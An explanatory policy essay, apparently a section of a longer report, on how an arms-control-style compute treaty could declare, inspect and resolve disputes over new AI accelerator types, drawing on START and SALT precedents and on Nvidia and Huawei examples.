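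Tape-out, when a company sends a chip's design file to the manufacturer, would give the earliest warning, but it is a weak trigger for a declaration. START's notice of a first prototype was useful partly because the other side could watch the prototype leave the factory, but satellites cannot detect a design file being sent. The declared figures would also be provisional, because engineers settle a chip's clock speed only after testing samples. In 2024, Nvidia had to change one of the masks for its Blackwell chips after tape-out because too few of the chips were usable.

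A front company can hide who is behind a design. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, yet at least one 910B contained a TSMC die. The United States later blacklisted Sophgo, a Chinese design firm suspected of ordering such dies on Huawei's behalf. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

Samples are closer to START's prototypes, but START's limit of 20 test flights has no equivalent here, because outsiders can't see a chip being tested in a laboratory. A treaty would have to limit the number of samples instead. A fixed number of chips would not work well, because if the treaty exempted the first 1,000 of each type, and a new type had Rubin's claimed TPP of 140,000, the exempt samples would equal about 8,800 H100s. An exemption for 1,000 H100-equivalents would allow only 113 of these chips, which makers might find too few, since one of Nvidia's racks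 holds 72.

If a state declared a new accelerator only when the first one was installed, the declaration would come too late. Suppose a factory processes 2,000 wafers a month and gets 50 working dies from each. With two dies in each package, it makes 50,000 accelerators a month. If four months pass between the start of volume production and the first installation, the owner has 200,000 accelerators of a type that nobody has declared.

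The first sale would be an even worse trigger for declaration, because some companies make accelerators for their own use. Google ran its first AI chip, the TPU, in its data centres for more than a year before announcing it in May 2016. A treaty that required declaration only at first sale would not have covered it.

A better schedule would tie reporting to both samples and production. The state would report the accelerator's expected performance before the first samples left the factory. It would then make a full declaration 60 days before the first installation, or within five days of total output passing 1,000 H100-equivalents, whichever came first. If output passed that level on 20 October 2028 and the first installation was planned for 15 January 2029, the declaration would be due by 25 October under the production rule, instead of 16 November under the installation rule.

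A state could declare revisions to a chip under START's five-day rule for variants. Nvidia's 2024 mask change would not have needed a notice, because it did not alter the chip's functions. A state that cancelled a chip could report how many samples remained, as START required for cancelled missiles.

Under START, a party that declared a missile type retired still had to report the number and location of the remaining missiles every six months, or every three months for mobile ones. A compute treaty would need a similar rule, because accelerators keep working for years after their maker stops producing them.

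### A hypothetical database entry

The following invented entry shows what the record for the chip in the dated example might look like at the end of January 2029, and who would be allowed to see each part.

| Field | Hypothetical entry | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Type and declaring state | Example A2, State X | Public after launch |
| Product names | A2, A2 Pro | Public after launch |
| Compute dies | 2 per package, 800 mm² each | Public after launch |
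| Highest TPP | 32,000, at both 16 and 8 bits | Public after launch |
| Memory | 192 GB, at 7 TB/s | Public after launch |
| Link bandwidth | 1,600 GB/s, including the server connection | Public after launch |
| Closest declared type | Example A1, with a TPP of 20,000 (+60%) | Public after launch |
| Rating | 2.02 H100-equivalents | Public after launch |
| Output in the past 90 days | 40,000 packages, or about 80,900 H100-equivalents | Governments only |
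| Factories | Logic L-2, memory M-1, packaging P-4 | Inspectors only |
| Serial numbers | Separate list | Inspectors only |

The rating is the TPP divided by 15,824, the figure that Scher and colleagues assign to one H100. A treaty could choose a formula that also counted memory, and the entry already contains the figures needed for that. The technical figures would also serve as a baseline for judging later changes. SALT II had no such baseline for the SS-13.

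### What Nvidia and Huawei already publish

Both companies already publish much of the technical information in that entry, often long before they have to.

| Information | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Future chips | In March 2025, named generations up to 2028 | In September 2025, gave performance figures for chips planned up to late 2028 |
| Current specifications | Detailed data sheets | Presentations, product pages and some technical papers |
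| Independent benchmarks | Frequent results | Few results |
| Number of chips made | Occasional totals | Not published |
| Share of dies that work | Not published | Not published |
| Factories | Names its main suppliers | Does not name the maker of its latest chips |

Huawei's roadmap gave about three years' notice of the Ascend 970, including its speed and link bandwidth, while START required 48 hours' notice of a prototype. A roadmap isn't a commitment, but neither were the annual forecasts the parties exchanged under START.

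These published figures are biased upward, whereas treaty declarations might be biased downward. A company advertising a chip wants it to look fast, and Huawei also wants to show that sanctions are not holding it back. Under a treaty, a higher figure would use up more of the state's allowance, so the state would prefer a low one. Another government could compare the declared figure with the advertised one and, if the declared figure was lower, ask why.

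Benchmarks would help with this comparison. The best known, MLPerf, measures how long a system takes to train a standard AI model or how fast it runs one. Nvidia submits results regularly, but Huawei's chips have rarely appeared. Better software can also raise a chip's score without changing the hardware, so benchmarks are more useful for checking declared figures than for defining a type.

Production numbers are much harder to find. Nvidia reports revenue rather than a regular count of accelerators. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that it had shipped six million Blackwell chips in four quarters, but Nvidia was then counting the two dies in each package separately, so this probably meant about three million packages. Outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that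 year, but some industry estimates were much higher.

Inspectors would need to know a factory's yield, the share of dies that work, to calculate its output from the number of wafers it processed. Suppose a factory processed 10,000 wafers, each with 60 dies, and every accelerator needs two working dies. The factory made 120,000 accelerators if its yield was 40 percent and 210,000 if it was 70 percent. A state that declared 40 percent when the true yield was 70 percent could hide 90,000 accelerators. Yet yield is one of a chip factory's most closely guarded secrets, because competitors and customers could use it to work out what each chip costs to make.

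In its annual reports, Nvidia names TSMC as a manufacturer and lists its main memory suppliers, but does not match each product to a particular plant. Huawei publishes much less about its suppliers.

### Private companies hold the data

Private contractors built American missiles, but the US government bought them and had the data that START required it to declare. No government has comparable knowledge of Nvidia's next chip. A treaty would bind the United States but not Nvidia, so the government would have to get the information from the company.

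The United States could pass a law requiring chip designers to send their data to the Commerce Department, which would submit the declaration. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with it, and the Commerce Department issued regulations. The government would still be responsible to the other party if a company lied or made a mistake, so it would need powers to inspect records and punish false reports.

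National law helps less when production crosses borders. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. A treaty could require the designer's home state to declare the type and the authorities where the factory is located to declare the output. If the United States reported 40,000 accelerators and the factory's records showed 45,000, other parties to the treaty would ask about the difference.

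Taiwan's legal status complicates this, since China would not accept it as a state party. Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities without being a party to the treaty behind those inspections, and Scher and colleagues suggest following that arrangement. But cross-checking would work much better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, which are increasingly both designed and made in China. For those chips, the United States would have no foreign factory's records to compare with China's declaration.

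### Secrets and share prices

News about one product can move Nvidia's share price. In April 2025, its shares fell about 7 percent the day after it disclosed a new licence requirement for the H20 and an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. An official who read a notice that a new chip was six months late could make a lot of money by trading before the public found out. American law forbids federal employees from trading on such information but would be hard to enforce against officials in Beijing. Huawei has no publicly traded shares, so this problem mostly affects Nvidia and the two companies' listed suppliers.

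Some of START's confidentiality practices would help, such as delayed publication and limits on which officials could see the data. Parties to a compute treaty could keep specifications confidential until the maker announced the chip, then publish them. Serial numbers, like the identifiers of mobile missiles, could stay confidential permanently.

These practices protect information from the public but not from the other government, which is a bigger problem for chips than it was for missiles. The Soviet Union was not going to use the dimensions of an American missile to sell a competing product. China could pass Nvidia's plans to Huawei, and Nvidia would have no easy way to prove it. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. Nvidia would have at least as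 much reason to object.

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not resolve this. It would require the international body to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. The second rule would largely defeat the first for these two countries' companies. The second rule has a good purpose, because neither government would trust a body that could withhold evidence of cheating, but that evidence doesn't have to include every unreleased specification.

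One way around this is a cryptographic commitment. Before samples leave the factory, the maker's government runs the full specification through a standard formula that turns it into a short code, and gives only the code to the other side. After the launch it hands over the specification, and the other side runs the same formula. If a single digit has changed, the codes won't match. The specification would need a long random number added to it, or the other side could try likely specifications until one produced the code.

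This would prevent a state from changing its baseline later, and it would not reveal the chip early. Because it would give the other side no advance warning of what the chip could do, it would suit a treaty that counts chips after production better than one that limits their development.

### Factories under sanctions

Naming factories would be much riskier for Chinese makers than for Nvidia. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and the chip manufacturer SMIC in 2020. In December 2024 it added many more companies, including factories that it linked to Huawei. If China declared which plant made Huawei's Ascend 950 and who supplied its memory, it would give the US government a list of companies to sanction next. American officials could also penalise suppliers outside China for dealing with Huawei.

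START's confidentiality rules would not help here, because they did not stop the receiving government from using the information in its own decisions. The Soviet Union did not have this worry when it declared its missile factories, because an American embargo already covered its weapons industry and the factories did not depend on American suppliers.

The codes in the sample entry would give China some protection. It could declare that factory L-2 had made 40,000 accelerators without identifying L-2, then reveal the location to inspectors when they had a right to visit. The two governments could also agree not to use treaty data to enforce export controls. But once American officials learned a factory's name, they could still use it and claim to have found it through ordinary intelligence. China would therefore probably want sanctions on the declared factories eased before it named them.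 Washington has used those sanctions to slow Huawei, so getting an honest declaration might require letting Huawei make more chips.

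## How could a declared accelerator be checked and a disputed one settled?

American export rules already require something like a treaty exhibition for AI chips, though no government has yet exhibited one under a treaty. Since January 2026, an independent laboratory has had to test every shipment of chips such as the H200 before the exporter can send it to China under licence. The laboratory must confirm the chip's arithmetic performance, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows it to test a representative sample, which the laboratory picks itself, whereas the owner picked the missile for a START exhibition.

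Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The testing rule therefore had some practical use before then.

A treaty could not copy it unchanged. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there, and China would be unlikely to accept an American laboratory's results for a Huawei chip. The laboratory also has to confirm only that a chip performs "at or below" the declared figures. This suits an export limit, because an exporter is tempted to understate performance. A treaty would also need to catch overstatement, since an owner who overstates an old chip's performance can pass off a much faster chip as a variant of it.

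### A chip exhibition, step by step

Suppose a factory has finished its first 5,000 accelerators of a new type. An exhibition might go like this:

1. The owner gives the inspectors a list of the 5,000 serial numbers. The inspectors draw 12 at random and collect those accelerators from the warehouse.
2. They measure each package and X-ray it to count the dies and memory stacks.
3. They run agreed test programs on all 12, recording the arithmetic rate at each precision, the memory's capacity and bandwidth, the link bandwidth and the power draw.
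4. They open four of the accelerators and photograph the dies. They also cut through some of the dies and memory stacks to count the layers.
5. They seal another four, with a copy of the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), in a store that neither government can open alone. The owner gets the last four back.

The test programs have to come before the teardown, because opening an accelerator usually destroys it.

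| Step | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing samples | The owner did not build special chips for the exhibition | Size of the batch |
| Measuring and X-raying | Package size, number of memory stacks, dies that lie side by side | Package layout, which any buyer can see |
| Test programs | Speed the chip reaches with the software supplied | Its strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks |
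| Teardown | Die area, number of computing blocks, manufacturing process, type of memory | Potentially the whole design and much of the manufacturing method |
| Sealing samples | What the type was like when its owner declared it | Nothing new, unless someone breaks the seals |

Private companies already do teardowns without the maker's help. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained Huawei's Ascend 910C and completed its first analyses. It found in multiple samples dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

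Teardowns can also settle arguments about how a factory made a chip. After months of speculation about the process behind Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported physical measurements showing that it was N+3, an improved 7-nanometre process from SMIC.

But a single measurement can mislead. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined the same processor at a teardown laboratory in Oregon and found that its closest metal lines were 32.5 nanometres apart, about 10 percent tighter than in Intel's latest laptop chips. Yet *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's process is 38 percent behind Intel's on transistor density. If a treaty identified process generations by line spacing alone, it would rank SMIC ahead of Intel.

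Teardowns reveal so much detail that makers also have reason to fear them. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the dimensions of each layer and the complete set of masks that SMIC used to print the circuits. Anyone can buy a phone and do the same, so a treaty teardown of a chip on open sale would reveal little that rivals couldn't already learn. It would reveal much more about accelerators that a company builds only for its own data centres.

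Inspectors could limit how much of a chip's design they see by agreeing on a maximum resolution. Infrared light passes through silicon, so they could photograph a die from the back and see features down to about one micrometre. The H100's 144 computing blocks share a die of 814 square millimetres, so each is about two millimetres across and would be easy to count. Lines 32.5 nanometres apart would be about 30 times too fine to see. Infrared imaging would not work on new designs that put the power wiring on the back of the die, because the metal would block the view.

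X-rays taken from above have a similar weakness, because chipmakers increasingly stack silicon in layers. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes one such processor. Huawei's new accelerator memory bonds a stack of five wafers to a control chip, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Inspectors might have to cut through a sample to count the layers.

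### What the inspectors could miss

The test programs show only how fast a chip ran during the test. Even good software often reaches only 70 to 80 percent of an H100's peak rate, and the owner of a new chip has a reason to supply bad software. Inspectors could compare the result with a peak rate calculated from the teardown. If a die has 100 computing blocks, each able to do 2,048 multiply-adds per clock cycle, and runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, its peak is about 614 trillion operations per second, counting each multiply-add as two operations. A test result of 300 trillion would need an explanation. However, a photograph that shows the number of blocks may not show how much each can do.

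Disabled units make this comparison harder. The Ascend 950PR that Huawei launched in March 2026 had up to 112 gigabytes of memory, on a card with a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026). Both are exactly seven-eighths of the figures on Huawei's roadmap, which would be consistent with a product that has an eighth of its memory switched off. Its 4-bit rate of 1,560 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 6,240, which is 22 percent below the roadmap's 8,000. An inspector would want to know whether Huawei could restore the missing performance with an update, and testing the chip as sold would not show this.

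A chip could also have a hidden faster mode. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Firmware could similarly recognise an agreed test program and slow the chip down. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the size of the calculations on the day, or by running ordinary AI models instead of a standard test. They could also ask why an accelerator that supposedly draws 400 watts has power circuits and cooling for 800. But if a mode switches on only after someone enters a secret code, performance tests can't prove that it isn't there.

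The design reviews that Scher and Thiergart propose would give inspectors a better chance of finding such a mode. To protect the maker's secrets, they suggest leaving the reviews to a small group of experts from each country under strict information security.

Faster software may also arrive after the exhibition. Inspectors could then install the new firmware on one of the sealed samples and repeat the original tests, which would show how much of any performance gain came from software. Some chips have rollback protection, which prevents anyone from reinstalling old firmware after an update, but it would not stop the maker from issuing a faster version, because the maker controls which updates the chip accepts.

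The sealed samples might still differ from later production. TechInsights found TSMC dies in its 910C samples, but Huawei was also producing the chip at SMIC, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. If inspectors had taken their 12 samples from the TSMC batch, they would have learned little about the speed or power draw of the SMIC version.

### Random checks in data centres

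Inspectors can deal with this problem by checking randomly chosen accelerators already in use. Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators of one declared type, and 5 percent of them differ from the sealed samples. Each check has a 95 percent chance of picking a chip that matches the samples, so the chance that 59 checks all pick matching chips is 0.95^59, or about 4.9 percent. Inspectors who make 59 checks therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip that differs.

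| Share of chips that differ | Number among 100,000 | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the stock, so 59 would also be enough for a million accelerators. But the calculation assumes that each check detects any difference. If the test catches only four out of five altered chips, inspectors need 74 checks.

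The checks also have to be spread randomly over the whole stock. If the owner has put all the altered chips in 5 percent of the racks, inspectors who test every accelerator in one random 72-chip rack have only a 5 percent chance of finding any, even though they test more chips than they would in 59 scattered checks.

Inspectors could check most accelerators in place with a short test, without a teardown, and remove only a few for closer study. They would have to start soon after telling the owner which chips they had chosen, or the owner could change the firmware first. They would also need to confirm each chip's identity, and Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart propose a secret key inside each chip or a "physical unclonable function", which identifies a chip by tiny variations from its manufacture. They estimate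 that a reliable version would take one to three years.

Random checks cover only registered chips. To find unregistered ones, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Belfield proposes a chip registry followed by random audits. Scher and colleagues would add challenge inspections, whistleblowers and monitoring of electricity use.

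### What could replace flight tests and telemetry?

American radars and ships could observe the SS-25 in flight even when the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry, but they would not be able to observe an accelerator on a laboratory bench.

Purchased samples are the best independent source. A government can buy an accelerator through an ordinary customer and compare it with the sealed samples, without relying on the owner to choose or prepare it. However, the seller's government may punish whoever does the testing. Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process* reports that China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, the month Bloomberg reported the foreign parts in the 910C. The firm still analysed the Kirin 9030, a phone chip, two months later, but phones are much easier to buy than data-centre accelerators. A treaty could give each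 side the right to buy a few accelerators of every type and protect the laboratories that test them. The owner would have to hand over samples of any chips that are not on sale.

Inspectors can use supply-chain data to check both the number of accelerators and their design. Suppose a state declares 60,000 accelerators with six memory stacks each, which would use 360,000 stacks, but its supplier's records show 480,000. The state may have made 20,000 undeclared accelerators, or each declared one may have eight stacks. Inspectors could then ask the state about both possibilities. As with factory records, this check works best when the supplier is in another country.

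Test logs would be the closest equivalent to telemetry. Factories test finished chips and record which parts work and how fast they run, so the owner could share these records as the START parties shared their tapes. But the Americans could compare a Soviet tape with their own recording of the missile's broadcast, made from a ship. Nobody outside the factory has a second copy of a chip's test log, so inspectors would have to choose some entries at random, find those chips and retest them.

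Complete logs would also reveal the factory's yield. The owner could instead commit to each entry with a cryptographic code, as for unreleased specifications, and show only the entries that inspectors choose. The codes would have to cover every chip, including the failures, because otherwise the owner could leave out the fast ones.

Electricity use is less helpful for identifying a new type. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and propose comparing a data centre's expected power use with its actual use to detect undeclared chips. But if the owner replaces each H100 with an accelerator that is three times as fast and draws the same power, the meter reading will not change. More detailed measurements might reveal the replacement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the physical signatures of chips, such as patterns in their power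 use, against what inspectors would expect from the declared work.

Belfield describes another remote test, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to random chips. A late answer suggests the chip is busy with undeclared work. The test could not expose an accelerator that is faster than its owner admits, because the accelerator could finish early and wait before answering.

### The SS-25 dispute with a chip

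The SS-25 dispute lasted for years because the two sides had no agreed measurement of the older SS-13. A dispute over accelerators could last for the same reason. Suppose a compute treaty exempts chip types introduced before 2024 because hospitals and universities still use them. Suppose it also lets owners replace exempt chips one for one with variants of any exempt type, and counts a chip as a variant if it is within 20 percent of the older one.

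State Y has 100,000 exempt accelerators. In 2029 it announces that it will replace them with the B2, which it declares as a variant of the B1, an obscure chip from 2022. Both sides test the B2 and agree that its TPP is 10,000. Y claims that the B1 reached 8,500, which would make the B2 only 18 percent faster. It says it has scrapped its last B1s.

State Z has never had a B1 to test, so it estimates the chip's TPP from old product sheets and benchmark results. Its estimate is 6,500, but it admits this could be wrong by 30 percent in either direction. The B1's TPP could therefore be anywhere from 4,550 to 8,450, which would make the B2 between 18 and 120 percent faster. The B2 counts as a variant only if the B1's TPP is at least 8,333, which is near the top of Z's range. Z is probably right that the B2 is a new type, but can't prove it.

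If the B2 is a variant, all 100,000 are exempt. If it is a new type, they count as about 63,200 H100-equivalents. The outcome depends on the treaty's rules:

| Rule | Result for the B2 |
|---|---|
| Z must prove that the chips differ | Variant, exempt |
| The parties measured the B1 when the treaty began and found a TPP of 6,000 | New type, 67% faster |
| Nobody measured the B1, but Y must prove that the chips are similar enough | New type, unless Y shows that the B1 reached 8,333 |
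| The B2 has a provisional rating during the dispute | Counts as 0.63 H100-equivalents until the parties agree |

The 67 percent in the second row is deliberately the same as the SS-25's gain in throw-weight over the SS-13 on START's figures.

### Measuring the old chips first

An early measurement would have prevented this dispute. Even if inspectors had measured the B1 10 percent too low, its true TPP would have been about 6,700, still well below 8,333.

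The main objection is the amount of work. Companies have sold dozens of older accelerators, some of them hard to find, and much of the effort would go into types that nobody ever disputes. The treaty could reduce the work by letting owners choose which types to submit, provided that an unmeasured type cannot serve as a baseline. Y could then keep the B1 secret, but it could not later introduce a variant of it.

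Owners would also try to make their old chips look fast. They could submit their best examples for testing, raise the clock speed or use newer software than the chip had when it was on sale. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the samples themselves and test them with the clock speed and software from a fixed date. For an accelerator that went out of production years ago, they might have only a few worn examples to choose from.

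### Making the declaring state prove sameness

If nobody measured the B1, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Z's evidence doesn't rule out Y's claim, so Z loses if it has to prove a difference, and Y loses if it has to prove that the chips are similar enough.

The rule would have to apply automatically, because if a commission had to vote on whether Y had met its burden, Y could block the decision, as either side could under SALT and START. The treaty could instead treat the B2 as a new type until both sides agree that it is a variant.

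This can punish an honest state for poor records. Y may have scrapped its B1s years before anyone thought of a treaty, and the factory may have deleted the test logs. Z could also keep rejecting the evidence as insufficient. The treaty should therefore specify what evidence would be enough, for example five surviving chips that match factory records from before the treaty and pass the agreed tests.

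The Federation of American Scientists demanded conclusive evidence against the SS-25, which was a reasonable standard for an accusation. Y, however, is asking for an exemption. If it fails to prove its case, it has broken no rule and can still build the B2, as long as it counts the chips towards its limit. The case for putting the burden of proof on Y would be much weaker if new types were banned, as SALT II banned a second new type of ICBM.

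### A provisional rating during the dispute

Without a provisional rating, Y gains from delay. If it makes 5,000 B2s a month and the dispute lasts 18 months, it will have 90,000 exempt accelerators, equal to about 56,900 H100s, before anyone decides whether they should count. A provisional rating of 0.63 gives Y a reason to produce its evidence quickly. The rating should come from the B2's measured performance, because a compromise halfway between the two sides' positions would encourage both to exaggerate.

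But the same rule gives Z a reason to make tactical challenges. Suppose Y has room for only 30,000 more H100-equivalents under its limit. If each B2 counts as 0.63, Y can make about 47,500 of them before it has to stop, a little over nine months into the dispute. Z could slow Y's production this way even if it had no serious doubts about the chip, and could do the same with Y's next release.

Z should therefore have to submit its own estimate of the B1 with supporting evidence, and should have only a limited number of challenges a year, much as START limited inspections. A state that lost a challenge could also forfeit its next one. Y could exploit these limits by declaring several doubtful variants at once and hoping that Z runs out of challenges.

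A deadline would help too, but the countdown should start only after Y has handed over the samples and logs that the treaty requires. Otherwise Y could withhold them and wait for the provisional rating to expire. The two governments would then need someone to certify that Y had handed everything over. They might accept a third-country laboratory for this even if neither would let it decide whether the B2 was a new type.
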